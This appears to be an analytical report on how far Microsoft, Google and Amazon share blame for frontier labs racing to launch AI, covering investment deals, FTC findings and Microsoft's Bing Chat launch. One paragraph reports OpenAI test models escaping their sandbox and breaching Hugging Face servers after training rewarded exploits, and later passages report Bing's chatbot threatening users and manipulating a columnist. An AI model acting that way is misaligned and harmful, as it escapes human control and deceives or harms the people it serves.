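# How far Microsoft, Google and Amazon share the blame for the race to launch frontier AI

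## Who are the partners, and what would it mean to blame them?

Microsoft, Amazon and Google run the three largest cloud businesses, renting out machines in data centres they own. Firms that do this at the largest scale are called hyperscalers. Between them, the three also hold large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. These two companies are frontier labs, which train the most capable general AI models. Training those models takes enormous amounts of compute, meaning chips, servers and the power to run them. Below, a lab's "partner" means a hyperscaler that both supplies it with compute and invests in it.

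Many people think the labs build and release models faster than is safe. If so, some of the blame may belong to the companies that fund the labs and supply their computers. How much is hard to judge, partly because "blame" can mean several things.

### The labs and their partners

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and had 100 million users within two months, according to a history of its dealings with Microsoft by the technology news site GeekWire. Since October 2025 its business has been a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, still governs it and holds 26% of the equity, Jacobs reports in *Microsoft now owns 27% of OpenAI*.

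Anthropic makes the Claude models. Based on figures in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, it took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. It went public on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its seven co-founders keep control through a single special share.

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. It has put in about $13.75 billion in total and held roughly 27% of the company after the 2025 restructuring. The two companies have since loosened their ties. Microsoft's exclusive rights ended in April 2026 (HotHardware, *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*). OpenAI now buys compute from Amazon, Oracle and Google as well as from Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and Microsoft has begun to train its own models.

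Amazon is a partner of both OpenAI and Anthropic. It backed OpenAI before Microsoft did, and OpenAI listed Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), among its donors. The day after OpenAI's launch, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote to his team that "AWS seems to have sneaked in there." Amazon's larger investment today is in Anthropic. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon has invested about $18 billion and holds 14.6% of the company. Windows Central's *Microsoft watched OpenAI collect 110 billion dollars* reports that Amazon also joined OpenAI's February 2026 funding round, which Microsoft did not join.

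Google holds 13.4% of Anthropic and rents it chips. It also makes Gemini, a family of frontier models that it sells to many of the businesses Anthropic wants as customers, so it is Anthropic's partner as well as a rival of both labs. If Google rushes Gemini to market, it is the principal, the one who commits the wrong (if it is a wrong), and we can blame it without a theory of shared guilt. If Anthropic rushes Claude to market using Google's chips, Google can at most be an accomplice, someone who knowingly helps or encourages another's wrong. Amazon, with its Nova models, and Microsoft, with its new MAI models, are in a similar position. Anthropic's prospectus describes all three as companies that "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors."

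### Is racing wrong?

A lab is racing when it develops or launches AI faster than it would judge safe if its rivals were not doing the same. A lab that moves quickly because it honestly believes its model is ready may be careless or mistaken, but it is not racing in this sense.

The main complaint against racing is that it imposes risk on people who never agreed to bear it. A man who drives past a school at twice the speed limit to beat a friend to the next town does something wrong even if nobody is hurt. Lack of consent cannot be the whole complaint, because careful drivers also endanger pedestrians without asking them. But a careful driver can justify his conduct to those pedestrians, because the risk is small, everyone gains from having roads, and the same rules apply to him and to them. The racing driver cannot justify his conduct this way, and neither can a lab that moves too fast by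 its own standards.

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal tests broke out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that OpenAI's staff had not directed the attack and did not know of it for several days. The models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's technical report on the incident points to the models' attempts to complete their cybersecurity test tasks, training that had sometimes rewarded them for exploiting flaws, and missed warnings. A monitoring tool had raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue.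 The break-in shows how a lab's work can harm outsiders who had no say in it. No source found so far ties it to pressure from a partner, so no partner should be blamed for it.

Some people think no one deserves blame for the race. They argue that if advanced AI will help to cure diseases, each year of delay means more deaths, among patients who did not consent to wait. OpenAI appealed to wider access when it announced its February 2026 funding, saying in a statement quoted by Windows Central that its new partnerships would help it bring frontier AI "to more people, more businesses, and more communities worldwide." Others value competition because it keeps a powerful technology from being controlled by a single group. The FTC, the US competition authority, had a related concern. It studied the partnerships between the hyperscalers and the labs because it feared they would leave too little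 competition, which is nearly the reverse of the complaint about racing. Others argue that if the democracies slow down, a less scrupulous state may take the lead.

These defences are not equally strong. The geopolitical one could justify racing a foreign rival, but OpenAI and Anthropic are both American, and it is not clear why one must hurry to beat the other. Competition between them might benefit the country, but someone would have to show that. The argument about spreading power is hard to reconcile with partnerships that tie a few labs to three very large suppliers. One company told the FTC that only a small number of developers could scale past the best current models, and that such partnerships were an important way for developers to stay ahead of competitors. The argument that the benefits would arrive sooner is the hardest to answer, because its defenders can admit the danger and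 still say the benefits justify the risk. Whether they are right depends on how large the danger is, and informed people disagree widely about that.

Whether racing is wrong remains disputed, and this report does not settle the question. The rest of it assumes that racing is wrong. Readers who reject that assumption can treat the conclusions about the partners' blame as conditional on it.

### Three kinds of responsibility

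Suppose someone says that Microsoft is responsible for a product that OpenAI launched too early. The speaker may mean only that Microsoft was one of the causes, because without its money and machines the launch would not have happened, or not so soon. This is causal responsibility, and many companies have it, including the chip maker and the electricity company. Or the speaker may mean that Microsoft deserves blame, which is moral responsibility, or that a court could make Microsoft pay or stop, which is legal responsibility.

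Any of these can exist without the others. A manufacturer may owe damages for a defect it could not have discovered, without deserving moral blame. A man who gives a burglar a crowbar that the burglar never uses has not contributed to the burglary, but he has still behaved badly. And a court may resolve a claim without deciding whether anyone did wrong. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the lab's turn from its nonprofit mission. *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that his claims failed in May 2026 because he had filed them too late. We can infer little from that outcome about whether Microsoft behaved well.

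Whether Microsoft was at fault in 2023 is a separate question from what it ought to do now, and the answers can differ because its power has changed. According to the filings that GeekWire read, Microsoft had supplied 85% of the invested capital under the 2019 agreement and so held an effective veto over OpenAI's major decisions. OpenAI now has several suppliers, and a threat from any one of them would carry less weight. Both Microsoft's past blame and its present duties depend partly on what it had the power to prevent at the time in question. Even a company that did nothing wrong in the past may have heavy duties now if it is well placed to act.

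### The conditions of blame

Philosophers disagree about the details, but most accounts of blame ask about four things.

The accused must have helped bring the wrong about, either by doing something or by failing to do something. The man with the crowbar is blameworthy for trying to help, but not for the burglary's success. This is the easiest condition for the partners to meet, since the labs train and run their models largely on the partners' machines.

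Blame requires knowledge, or at least a culpable lack of it. The partners learn a good deal about their labs. One hyperscaler told the FTC that the information it received was a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure." But a partner can know how many chips a lab will want in three years without knowing that the lab will cut short a safety test next month, which is the knowledge that matters for blame.

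The partners' strongest defence is that they didn't control the labs. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* notes that Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no votes and that Amazon has neither a board seat nor an observer there. Google's shares carry no votes either, and Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board when ChatGPT came out. This would be a good answer to the charge that the partners ran the labs, but it is a poor answer to the charge that they helped. A shopkeeper who sells a knife to a customer shouting threats can't control what the customer does with it, but he can refuse the sale. An accomplice needs control only over his own contribution, and a company has that at least until it signs a supply contract.

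Finally, the accused company must have had a reasonable alternative, one that required no more sacrifice than we could fairly ask of it. Morality does not usually require a company to ruin itself, but a smaller profit would not ruin a very profitable one.

All of these except perhaps the last plainly come in degrees, and so does blame. A partner that intended a reckless launch is worse than one that foresaw it, which is worse than one that should have foreseen it but did not check. A partner that fails the knowledge condition through no fault of its own has an excuse, which means that the launch was wrong but the partner is not to blame for it. Defenders of fast competition offer a justification, which is stronger than an excuse because it means that the launch was not wrong. Assuming that racing is wrong rules out this justification, but the partners can still plead excuses.

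### Why the shares need not add up to 100%

Microsoft can deserve more blame without OpenAI deserving any less, because blame is not a fixed total that the companies divide between them.

Suppose Ruth wants to burn down her neighbour's barn but can't afford petrol. Omar, who knows her plan, buys the petrol and drives her to the farm, and Ruth lights the match. If she had been able to afford the petrol, she would have done it alone and been fully to blame. With Omar's help she does the same thing for the same reason, so it is hard to see why his involvement should make her any less guilty. Yet Omar is plainly guilty too. If we had to use numbers, we might give Ruth 100% of the blame and Omar 60%. The total can exceed 100%, because otherwise Ruth could halve her guilt by bringing one equally willing friend, and cut it to a tenth by bringing nine.

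The shares of blame can also add up to less than the whole. Suppose Omar believed the petrol was for a lawnmower, and Ruth had good reason to think the barn was her own. The barn still burns, but there may be hardly any blame to share.

Damages, unlike guilt, have a fixed total. If the barn cost $50,000, the neighbour should get $50,000 once, so whatever Omar pays reduces what Ruth owes. Courts therefore have reason to divide damages, and people can easily make the mistake of dividing guilt the same way. Finding OpenAI wholly to blame for an early launch would still leave open how much blame Microsoft deserves, and judging Microsoft harshly would not make OpenAI any less guilty.

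### The evidence, and who chose it

Much of what we know about the partners' private conduct comes from exhibits in Musk's lawsuit. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents, including emails, text messages, slide decks and deposition transcripts, and warned before the trial that they were a "partial record selected to support his claims." Microsoft declined to comment on them. The public versions omit some details, including the names of people OpenAI and Microsoft considered for OpenAI's board. Some of the testimony is second- or third-hand. For example, Mira Murati, who ran OpenAI's partnerships in 2022, testified about what Altman had said Microsoft's executives wanted. The trial later added two weeks of testimony, which gave the defendants a chance to answer. Genuine text messages are still good evidence of what their senders wrote at the time, but because Musk's lawyers chose which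 ones to include, they are poor evidence of what the senders wrote on other days.

There is no comparable record for Amazon and Google. Anthropic did publish its financing agreements with both on 26 October 2026, among 33 exhibits to its stock market filing, but these contracts do not show what executives said to one another. Anthropic also blacked out large parts of them. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists among the missing items the revenue targets on which some of Google's money depends and the amounts of computing capacity that release Amazon's. Those are the figures one would want for judging how much pressure the deals create. The FTC did obtain internal documents from the hyperscalers. The writer of one feared that the company would miss out if it waited for its own models to mature, but the FTC does not name the company.

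The evidence is therefore lopsided. Microsoft's conduct will often look worse than Amazon's or Google's, and some of the difference may exist only because Musk sued Microsoft.

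## How do compute-for-equity deals put pressure on a lab?

None of the three partners runs OpenAI or Anthropic, so if a partner makes a lab hurry, it does so mainly through money, usually in a compute-for-equity deal. The investor gets a stake in the lab, or similar rights, and the lab either receives much of the investment as the investor's cloud services or must spend it on them. According to Moore and Lang (2025), in *Tech giants, not unicorns, lead the race to deliver on AI’s promise*, only a small part of the $10 billion that Microsoft invested in 2023 went directly to OpenAI, and most of it was credit for Microsoft's cloud.

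### How the money moves

Suppose a hyperscaler invests $10 billion in a lab for a tenth of the company. It pays $2 billion in cash and $8 billion in cloud services, which the lab will use over two years. Providing those services costs the hyperscaler $5 billion in chips, power and staff. As the lab uses the services, the hyperscaler books $8 billion of cloud revenue. It has spent $7 billion for a stake priced at $10 billion. If the lab fails, the stake is worthless, but the hyperscaler still has the data centres and can rent them to other customers.

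The lab uses the compute to train a new model, which is ready in month 18. The model after that will cost $20 billion, but the lab's sales bring in only $3 billion a year, so it has to raise money again by month 24. Investors will want to see how well the new model sells. Suppose the safety staff ask for six more months of testing. If the managers agree, the model will come out just as the compute runs out, and they will have to ask for $20 billion before the new model has made any sales. The lab could then be unable to fund its next model, whereas a company living on its own profits would lose only six months of sales by waiting.

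The pressure in this example comes from the date the money runs out and what the lab needs to show by then. Nobody told the lab to hurry, and the hyperscaler may even have said, sincerely, that safety comes first.

Ordinary investors also like growth, so they create some of this pressure too. But a shareholder with no cloud business might want a loss-making lab to spend less on compute, whereas the hyperscaler receives that spending as revenue. The hyperscaler also earns more from a model with millions of users than from one used only by testers. The sums can become large even for Microsoft. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, reports on an analysis of Microsoft's filings that traces about 70% of its AI revenue to OpenAI.

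The same deal can also reduce the pressure. In the first year of the example, the lab does not have to sell anything, while a lab without a rich partner might have to charge customers from the start. The pressure is weakest just after a deal and strongest as the money runs out. It also depends on the lab's goals, since a lab content to keep selling its current model would not need $20 billion for the next one.

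### What the FTC found in the three partnerships

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. The staff's findings appeared a year later in the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). They included these sums, which the staff took from press reports and company announcements:

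| Partnership | Partner's investment | Lab's promised cloud spending |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, before any promise tied to Amazon's latest $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

On these figures, Anthropic had promised to spend more with Google than Google had invested in it. The staff call this "circular spending". Internal documents suggested that several of the companies saw the investment and the cloud contract as linked, although one hyperscaler had claimed publicly that they were separate matters handled by separate teams. One hyperscaler's list of reasons for its partnership put a large cloud commitment first. According to another document, if the lab in the example above ran out of money, the hyperscaler could recover the cost of building the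 data centres by reselling the capacity or using it itself.

The partners also share in the labs' revenue, and some have rights to advise them. At least one partnership lets the hyperscaler's senior executives consult with the lab, and at least one gives the hyperscaler advance notice of important decisions. The staff caution that the companies have used these rights to varying degrees. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024. The investor Reid Hoffman also sat on both companies' boards for more than three years, until he left OpenAI's in March 2023.

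Some of the information partners receive is commercial. One hyperscaler saw its lab's weekly revenue figures, so it would have noticed a slow month almost as soon as the lab did. Other information is more directly relevant to safety. The FTC staff found that the partnerships would give hyperscalers access to the labs' methods for developing models and their processes for testing and deploying them. A partner with that access would find it harder to claim it didn't know how its lab prepared a launch.

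At least one partnership had a contract term that directly affected launch dates. The lab had to keep the models on the hyperscaler's cloud level with those it sold itself, so it could not release a new model before the hyperscaler had it too. One hyperscaler called getting models at the same time its "core ask". A term like this ties the launch to the partner's readiness, which could delay a release as easily as speed it up, so it should not be counted as pressure to launch early.

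A lab that dislikes its partner's demands can't easily leave. It has promised to spend money on the partner's cloud, and it may have written its software for chips that only that partner rents out. OpenAI's public code suggests that the company was still moving to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after their 2019 deal. The harder it is to leave, the more pressure a lab feels to agree, even to a polite request.

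The FTC staff hid many names to protect trade secrets, so readers often cannot tell which hyperscaler a finding concerns. The staff were also studying competition and had no particular reason to look for shortened safety tests. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, dissented from the section on possible effects on competition, and Commissioner Andrew Ferguson joined her. She still thought the findings left "no doubt" that the three hyperscalers play significant roles in shaping how AI products develop. She wanted to examine next whether the contracts might restrict free speech. Neither she nor the staff asked whether the hyperscalers use their influence to speed up launches.

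### Microsoft's rights in OpenAI

Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019 gave it an effective veto over what the agreement called "Major Decisions". According to GeekWire, these included any change to OpenAI's structure, payments to its investors, and a merger or dissolution. GeekWire's list does not include launching a model. Fortune (2025) adds that OpenAI's investors had no vote on how its managers ran it, and that the nonprofit's board kept control. Microsoft could therefore stop OpenAI from selling or reorganising itself, but these terms did not let it order or forbid a launch.

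Some accounts also say Microsoft could end the 2019 deal if OpenAI changed its chief executive, but no court document found so far confirms this, and GeekWire's account of the filings does not mention it. Such a right would have given Microsoft strong leverage, because it could have punished the board for removing Altman. Until a court document confirms the right, it should not count against Microsoft.

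OpenAI's 2019 structure capped investors' returns, which might have reduced the pressure because an investor that has reached its limit gains nothing from further profit. OpenAI put its business in a new company whose investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, with anything above that going to the nonprofit, as the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* explains. But in July 2019 Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told colleagues that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She also noted that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make its real money from Azure. That is the more serious problem with the cap, because even a low one would have limited only the return on the investment, not what Microsoft could earn by selling OpenAI compute.

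By 2022 Microsoft's money apparently came with a sales target. Murati testified that OpenAI's most-cited goal that year was $100 million in revenue. According to her notes from the time, Altman had told employees that Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said OpenAI had to reach it to justify Microsoft's next investment of up to $10 billion. OpenAI hired more sales staff and built up its business with large companies.

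This is the best evidence that Microsoft put commercial pressure on OpenAI, but it has two weaknesses. It comes from Altman, and a chief executive who wants his staff to sell more has a reason to say that the investor insists on it. It also concerns revenue, which a lab can raise by selling its existing models harder. The release of ChatGPT that November does not fit the sales target well, because ChatGPT was free at first and Altman described it as a "research preview" of technology that OpenAI already had.

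In mid-January 2023, after ChatGPT had launched and shortly before Microsoft made its $10 billion investment, Nadella texted Altman to ask when OpenAI would start charging for it. Altman hoped to be ready by the end of the month but said "we can be flexible beyond that". He wrote that his only reason to rush was that OpenAI had run out of capacity and was giving users a bad service, and asked if Nadella had a preference. Nadella replied, "Overall getting this in place sooner is best." Two weeks later, Nadella asked how many subscribers there were. Altman said that legal issues had delayed the charge, and that OpenAI had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. The subscription began on 1 February at $20 a month.

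In these messages, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said when asked that he wanted revenue soon, but he didn't press for an unsafe release. Millions of people were already using ChatGPT, and charging some of them didn't expose anyone to a new model. OpenAI also let the date slip for its own reasons, and nothing in the messages GeekWire quotes suggests that Nadella objected.

Microsoft had a lot to gain. That same month its president, Brad Smith, sent its board a memo projecting a $92 billion return on $13 billion, about seven times the investment. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) calls the figure a target. But the FTC staff, relying on press reports, give the same $92 billion as the limit on the profits that OpenAI could allot to Microsoft, so it may have been the most Microsoft could earn rather than what it expected. According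 to GeekWire's report on Nadella's testimony, a footnote to the memo said the amount would grow by 20% a year from 2025, enough to double it in about four years. If the footnote described the limit, Microsoft had less reason to demand its profits early. Nadella told the jury that the return could just as easily have been zero. The memo shows that Microsoft had a motive, but not that it acted on it.

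### The new terms of 2025 and 2026

Microsoft's veto became most valuable when OpenAI wanted to reorganise. A funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on OpenAI converting into a public benefit corporation by the end of 2025. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who works on such deals, testified that Microsoft had "zero voting rights" at OpenAI but that the conversion needed Microsoft's approval. Microsoft could therefore have blocked the funding by withholding its approval.

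Microsoft and OpenAI disagreed about what OpenAI was worth. Microsoft's bankers estimated $122 billion to $177 billion, and OpenAI's estimated $353 billion. A September 2025 memorandum gave Microsoft 32.5% of OpenAI, which the SoftBank round diluted to about 27% by the time the deal closed on 28 October. The deal removed the limits on Microsoft's returns. Microsoft (2025) announced the same day that OpenAI had agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services and that Microsoft had given up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's compute. Six days later, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon.

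The new terms left OpenAI freer to choose suppliers but with far larger bills. It took in a little over $20 billion in 2025, so the Azure commitment alone equals about twelve years of sales at that rate. OpenAI can pay only if its sales grow enormously or investors keep putting money in, and a steady supply of impressive new models makes either easier. This is the same mechanism as in the worked example, on a much larger scale, and it no longer depends on what any Microsoft executive says.

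The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reports that when Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights in April 2026, it kept its claim to 20% of OpenAI's revenue until 2030, up to a limit. The Information, a technology news site, put the limit at $38 billion, which OpenAI would reach after $190 billion of sales. If that is right, Microsoft would receive the same total whether those sales came quickly or slowly, as long as they came before the 2030 deadline. But nothing now limits what Microsoft can earn from its shares in OpenAI.

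The companies also dropped the "AGI clause". Their contract defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Under the original terms, OpenAI's board could have cut Microsoft off from later models by declaring that OpenAI had built AGI. This gave Microsoft a reason to earn what it could before such a declaration. The 2025 deal had already weakened the clause by handing the decision to an independent panel and securing Microsoft's licence until 2032. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the Irish Times, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty." With its returns more certain, Microsoft has less reason to hurry OpenAI.

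Exclusivity also probably slowed OpenAI's growth. Microsoft wanted OpenAI to sell more, but for years it wanted the sales to happen on Azure. Windows Central's *The work we’re doing together remains ambitious* reports that OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, wrote in a leaked memo that the partnership had "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are".

### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

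Amazon and Google hold shares in Anthropic without votes, so they appear to have less formal power over it than Microsoft has had over OpenAI. But Microsoft had no votes at OpenAI either, and its money still mattered. Some of Google's money depends on revenue targets that resemble OpenAI's $100 million target. They are better evidence in one way, because they are written into a contract, while the evidence for OpenAI's target is what Altman told his staff. But the amounts are secret, and targets that Anthropic was sure to meet would put no pressure on it. Anthropic's revenue has grown so fast that it may have passed even demanding targets without trying.

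Some of Amazon's money depends instead on amounts of computing capacity. If Anthropic must buy these amounts, the contract rewards it for using more compute, and so perhaps for training and launching more models. The condition is not troubling if it refers to capacity that Amazon must deliver.

Having both Amazon and Google as partners gives Anthropic some protection, because it can turn to one if the other becomes too demanding. That protection shrinks as Anthropic builds its models around one partner's chips. FTC staff quote a press report that moving to Amazon's Trainium chips could make it harder for Anthropic to use other clouds. It is also hard to guess what Google wants, because a successful new Claude raises Google's cloud revenue and the value of its Anthropic shares but takes customers from Gemini.

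No source found so far shows anyone at Amazon or Google asking Anthropic to release a model sooner, but this is weak evidence that nobody did, because the sources don't include their private messages.

### Did the labs ask for it?

The partners can reply that the labs wanted this money and chose their own launch dates. There is a good deal of truth in this, at least for OpenAI, which seems to have needed little pressure from Microsoft to bring its work to market. According to OpenAI's own timeline, Musk told it in December 2018 to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it". It set up its profit-making company three months later. In February 2021, while negotiating another investment, Altman told Microsoft that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can".

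OpenAI's managers also kept control of launch dates. Two of its board members learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. When Nadella said in January 2023 that sooner was best, he was answering a question from Altman.

OpenAI had some power over Microsoft too. Nadella testified that Microsoft could not afford to build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, and had to take scarce machines away from its own AI teams. In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest $10 billion more, he wrote that he did not want it to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, a reference to IBM's early partnership with Microsoft in personal computers, which left Microsoft the stronger company. A lab knows that a partner that has staked so much on it can't easily threaten to leave.

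All this counts strongly against the claim that Microsoft forced OpenAI to race, but much less against the claim that Microsoft gave OpenAI a reason to. Suppose a courier asks his employer for a bonus for every parcel he delivers before noon. The employer agrees, and the courier starts driving too fast through a crowded town. He can't complain that his employer pushed him into it, because he asked for the bonus and chose his own speed. But the people crossing the road can complain about both of them, because they had no part in the bargain. If the employer could see how the bonus would affect the courier's driving, he should have considered those people before agreeing to it.

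## Did Microsoft launch Bing Chat too soon?

Most complaints against Microsoft concern what it encouraged OpenAI to do, but launching Bing Chat was Microsoft's own act. It built the chatbot into its search engine, Bing, and launched it on 7 February 2023 using GPT-4, which OpenAI did not release under its own name until March. If the launch was reckless, Microsoft was mainly responsible, and OpenAI bears at most a lesser share of the blame for supplying the model. OpenAI may even have asked Microsoft to slow down.

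### The tests in India

Microsoft had been testing a search chatbot, codenamed Sydney, in India for more than two years before the launch. On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user named Deepa Gupta complained about it on Microsoft's support forum. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Gupta wrote that Sydney "became rude" after a comparison with a robot named Sofia. When Gupta mentioned reporting it, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen and added, "You are alone and powerless. You are irrelevant and doomed."

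Mollman could not confirm that the exchange was genuine, and Microsoft did not comment on it. But the replies closely resemble those that American users received three months later, so Gupta probably did not invent them. Semafor found another user on the forum who wanted Microsoft to remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who answered seemed not to know what the complaint was about and asked whether it was "a Bing issue".

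In February 2023, Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, tweeted that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

A more serious charge about India concerns the model Microsoft used. Microsoft told reporters in February 2023 that it had begun the Indian tests with "earlier models". That may well have been true of 2020, but the company left out what happened in 2022. The Office of Senator Warren (2024), relying on the New York Times, wrote to Altman that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in Bing in India in 2022 before a safety board had approved it. Microsoft at first denied this, then reversed itself after a former OpenAI employee spoke out and reporters pursued the story.

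It is not clear which model insulted Gupta. If it was GPT-4, Microsoft had a direct warning about the model it was about to launch. If it was an older model, the complaint showed only that such a chatbot could become hostile to its users. Microsoft had known that since 2016, when it had to withdraw its Twitter chatbot, Tay, within a day of its launch for posting racist messages.

### The Deployment Safety Board

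The Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft and OpenAI ran together, should have approved GPT-4 first. In an account of its safety policies for the British government, Microsoft (2023) explained that the two companies had set up the board's procedures in 2021. A model that reached an agreed level of capability had to go to the board for review before its first release or its use in a product. Staff prepared papers for the board on the risks they had found and what they had done about them. Microsoft then carried out a separate review of the finished product.

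No source found so far names the board's members or shows how many each company appointed and whether either company could veto a release. This is a serious gap. If OpenAI's members had a veto, Microsoft deprived OpenAI of its best formal means of stopping the test by skipping the board. If Microsoft's members could outvote them, the board offered less protection than its name suggests, and skipping it mattered less.

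*India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (Madhyamam, 2026) summarises the findings on India from *The New Yorker*'s April 2026 investigation of OpenAI. It reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 on ordinary users of a search engine without telling them. Microsoft might say, with some justification, that a small trial is not a release and that companies use trials to gather the evidence a safety board needs. Even so, the users bore the risk of an unreviewed model without agreeing to it, which is the main complaint against racing in general.

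In its 2023 account, Microsoft listed GPT-4 among the models that had gone through the joint review, and did not mention India. That account could be accurate even though the test in India ran without the board's approval, since the board could have reviewed GPT-4 after the test and before the launch. Nothing found so far shows that the February launch also lacked approval. The breach therefore counts against the test in India, and against the launch only as evidence of how Microsoft treated safety checks when it was in a hurry.

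### What OpenAI knew

Accounts of OpenAI's role are hard to reconcile. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI advised Microsoft against the Indian test and that Microsoft went ahead anyway. It also reports that OpenAI's leadership did not learn of the test at the time. But OpenAI could not have advised against the test unless someone there knew of the plan. Perhaps staff knew and the board did not. Tasha McCauley, a director, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it.

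Altman may have known about the breach and said nothing, which is how the episode became one of the board's grievances against him, or he may not have known either. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the breach was "kind of completely ignored". If he is right, OpenAI deserves some blame too, because letting a partner break a joint safety rule without protest makes the next breach easier.

Madhyamam's article is second-hand and contains at least one error. It places Microsoft's admission after the New Yorker investigation, but Senator Warren's letter had already referred to the admission in August 2024.

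The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had also warned Microsoft about the dangers of rushing its technology into Bing without more training. OpenAI reportedly suggested that Microsoft go slower and was especially worried that the chatbot would give inaccurate or unhinged answers. HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency response centre, republished a summary of the Journal's report by the technology site Ars Technica. Lokmat Times' *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (2023) carries a similar summary from an Indian news agency, but it draws on the same report and so adds no independent support.

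If the report is accurate, Microsoft had heard from the people who knew the model best that this fault was likely. The report should be treated with some caution, because its unnamed sources spoke after Bing had embarrassed Microsoft, when people at OpenAI had reason to remember giving good advice. The two companies also competed for the same users, so OpenAI stood to gain if Bing arrived later. And OpenAI had released ChatGPT only ten weeks before Bing Chat, without telling some of its own directors. None of this makes the warning false, and Digital Trends judged soon afterwards that events had proved it right.

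### The launch and the limits

A photograph in Mollman's *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing* (2023) shows Altman at Microsoft's launch event on 7 February. OpenAI's chief executive was publicly supporting the product, whatever its staff had advised in private, so it is hard to treat OpenAI as a bystander whose objections Microsoft overrode.

Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited number of people from a waiting list. A week later Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, talked to it for two hours and tested the limits of what it would say. The chatbot wrote that its name was Sydney and that it wanted to escape its role as a search engine. It said it was in love with him and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. Other users posted conversations in which it insulted or threatened them.

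Microsoft responded within days by limiting conversation length. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* gives the early limit as five turns. Jordi Ribas, the vice president in charge of search, said very long sessions could confuse the model and lead to answers "in a tone that we did not intend". Bing Chat now politely refused to continue when a user asked about Sydney. Microsoft gradually relaxed the limit over the following months.

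### The pressure inside Microsoft

While Microsoft was preparing Bing Chat, it was shrinking one of the groups that might have urged it to wait. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reports on the ethics and society team, whose engineers, designers and philosophers helped product teams apply Microsoft's AI principles. The team had about 30 people in 2020. In October 2022 Microsoft cut it to about seven and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. On 6 March 2023, a month after the Bing launch, Microsoft told the remaining members that the team would close.

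After the October cut, a vice president named John Montgomery explained the decision to the team, and Platformer obtained a recording. He said pressure from Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and from Nadella was "very very high" to get OpenAI's latest models "into customers hands at a very high speed". An employee asked him to reconsider because of the harm the company's products could do to society. He declined, saying the pressures remained the same.

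Montgomery was describing what his superiors wanted, and a manager who is breaking up a team has a motive to blame them. Murati's evidence about OpenAI's sales target has the same weakness. But Montgomery was speaking privately, at the time, to people who would be affected by the result. He also seems to have made the remark in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The Wall Street Journal's sources attributed part of the rush to executives' unhappiness about the timing of ChatGPT's launch, and some Microsoft employees complained that ChatGPT was stealing Bing's "thunder". ChatGPT's launch may explain why the pressure grew, but Montgomery's remark suggests that it was already high.

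Microsoft told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would be worth $2 billion a year in revenue.

The team had already seen Microsoft act against its advice. In 2022 the team studied Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions, and found that naming an artist could produce images almost indistinguishable from that artist's work. It proposed blocking the names of living artists. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in a few test countries that October without doing so. Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch to address the team's concerns.

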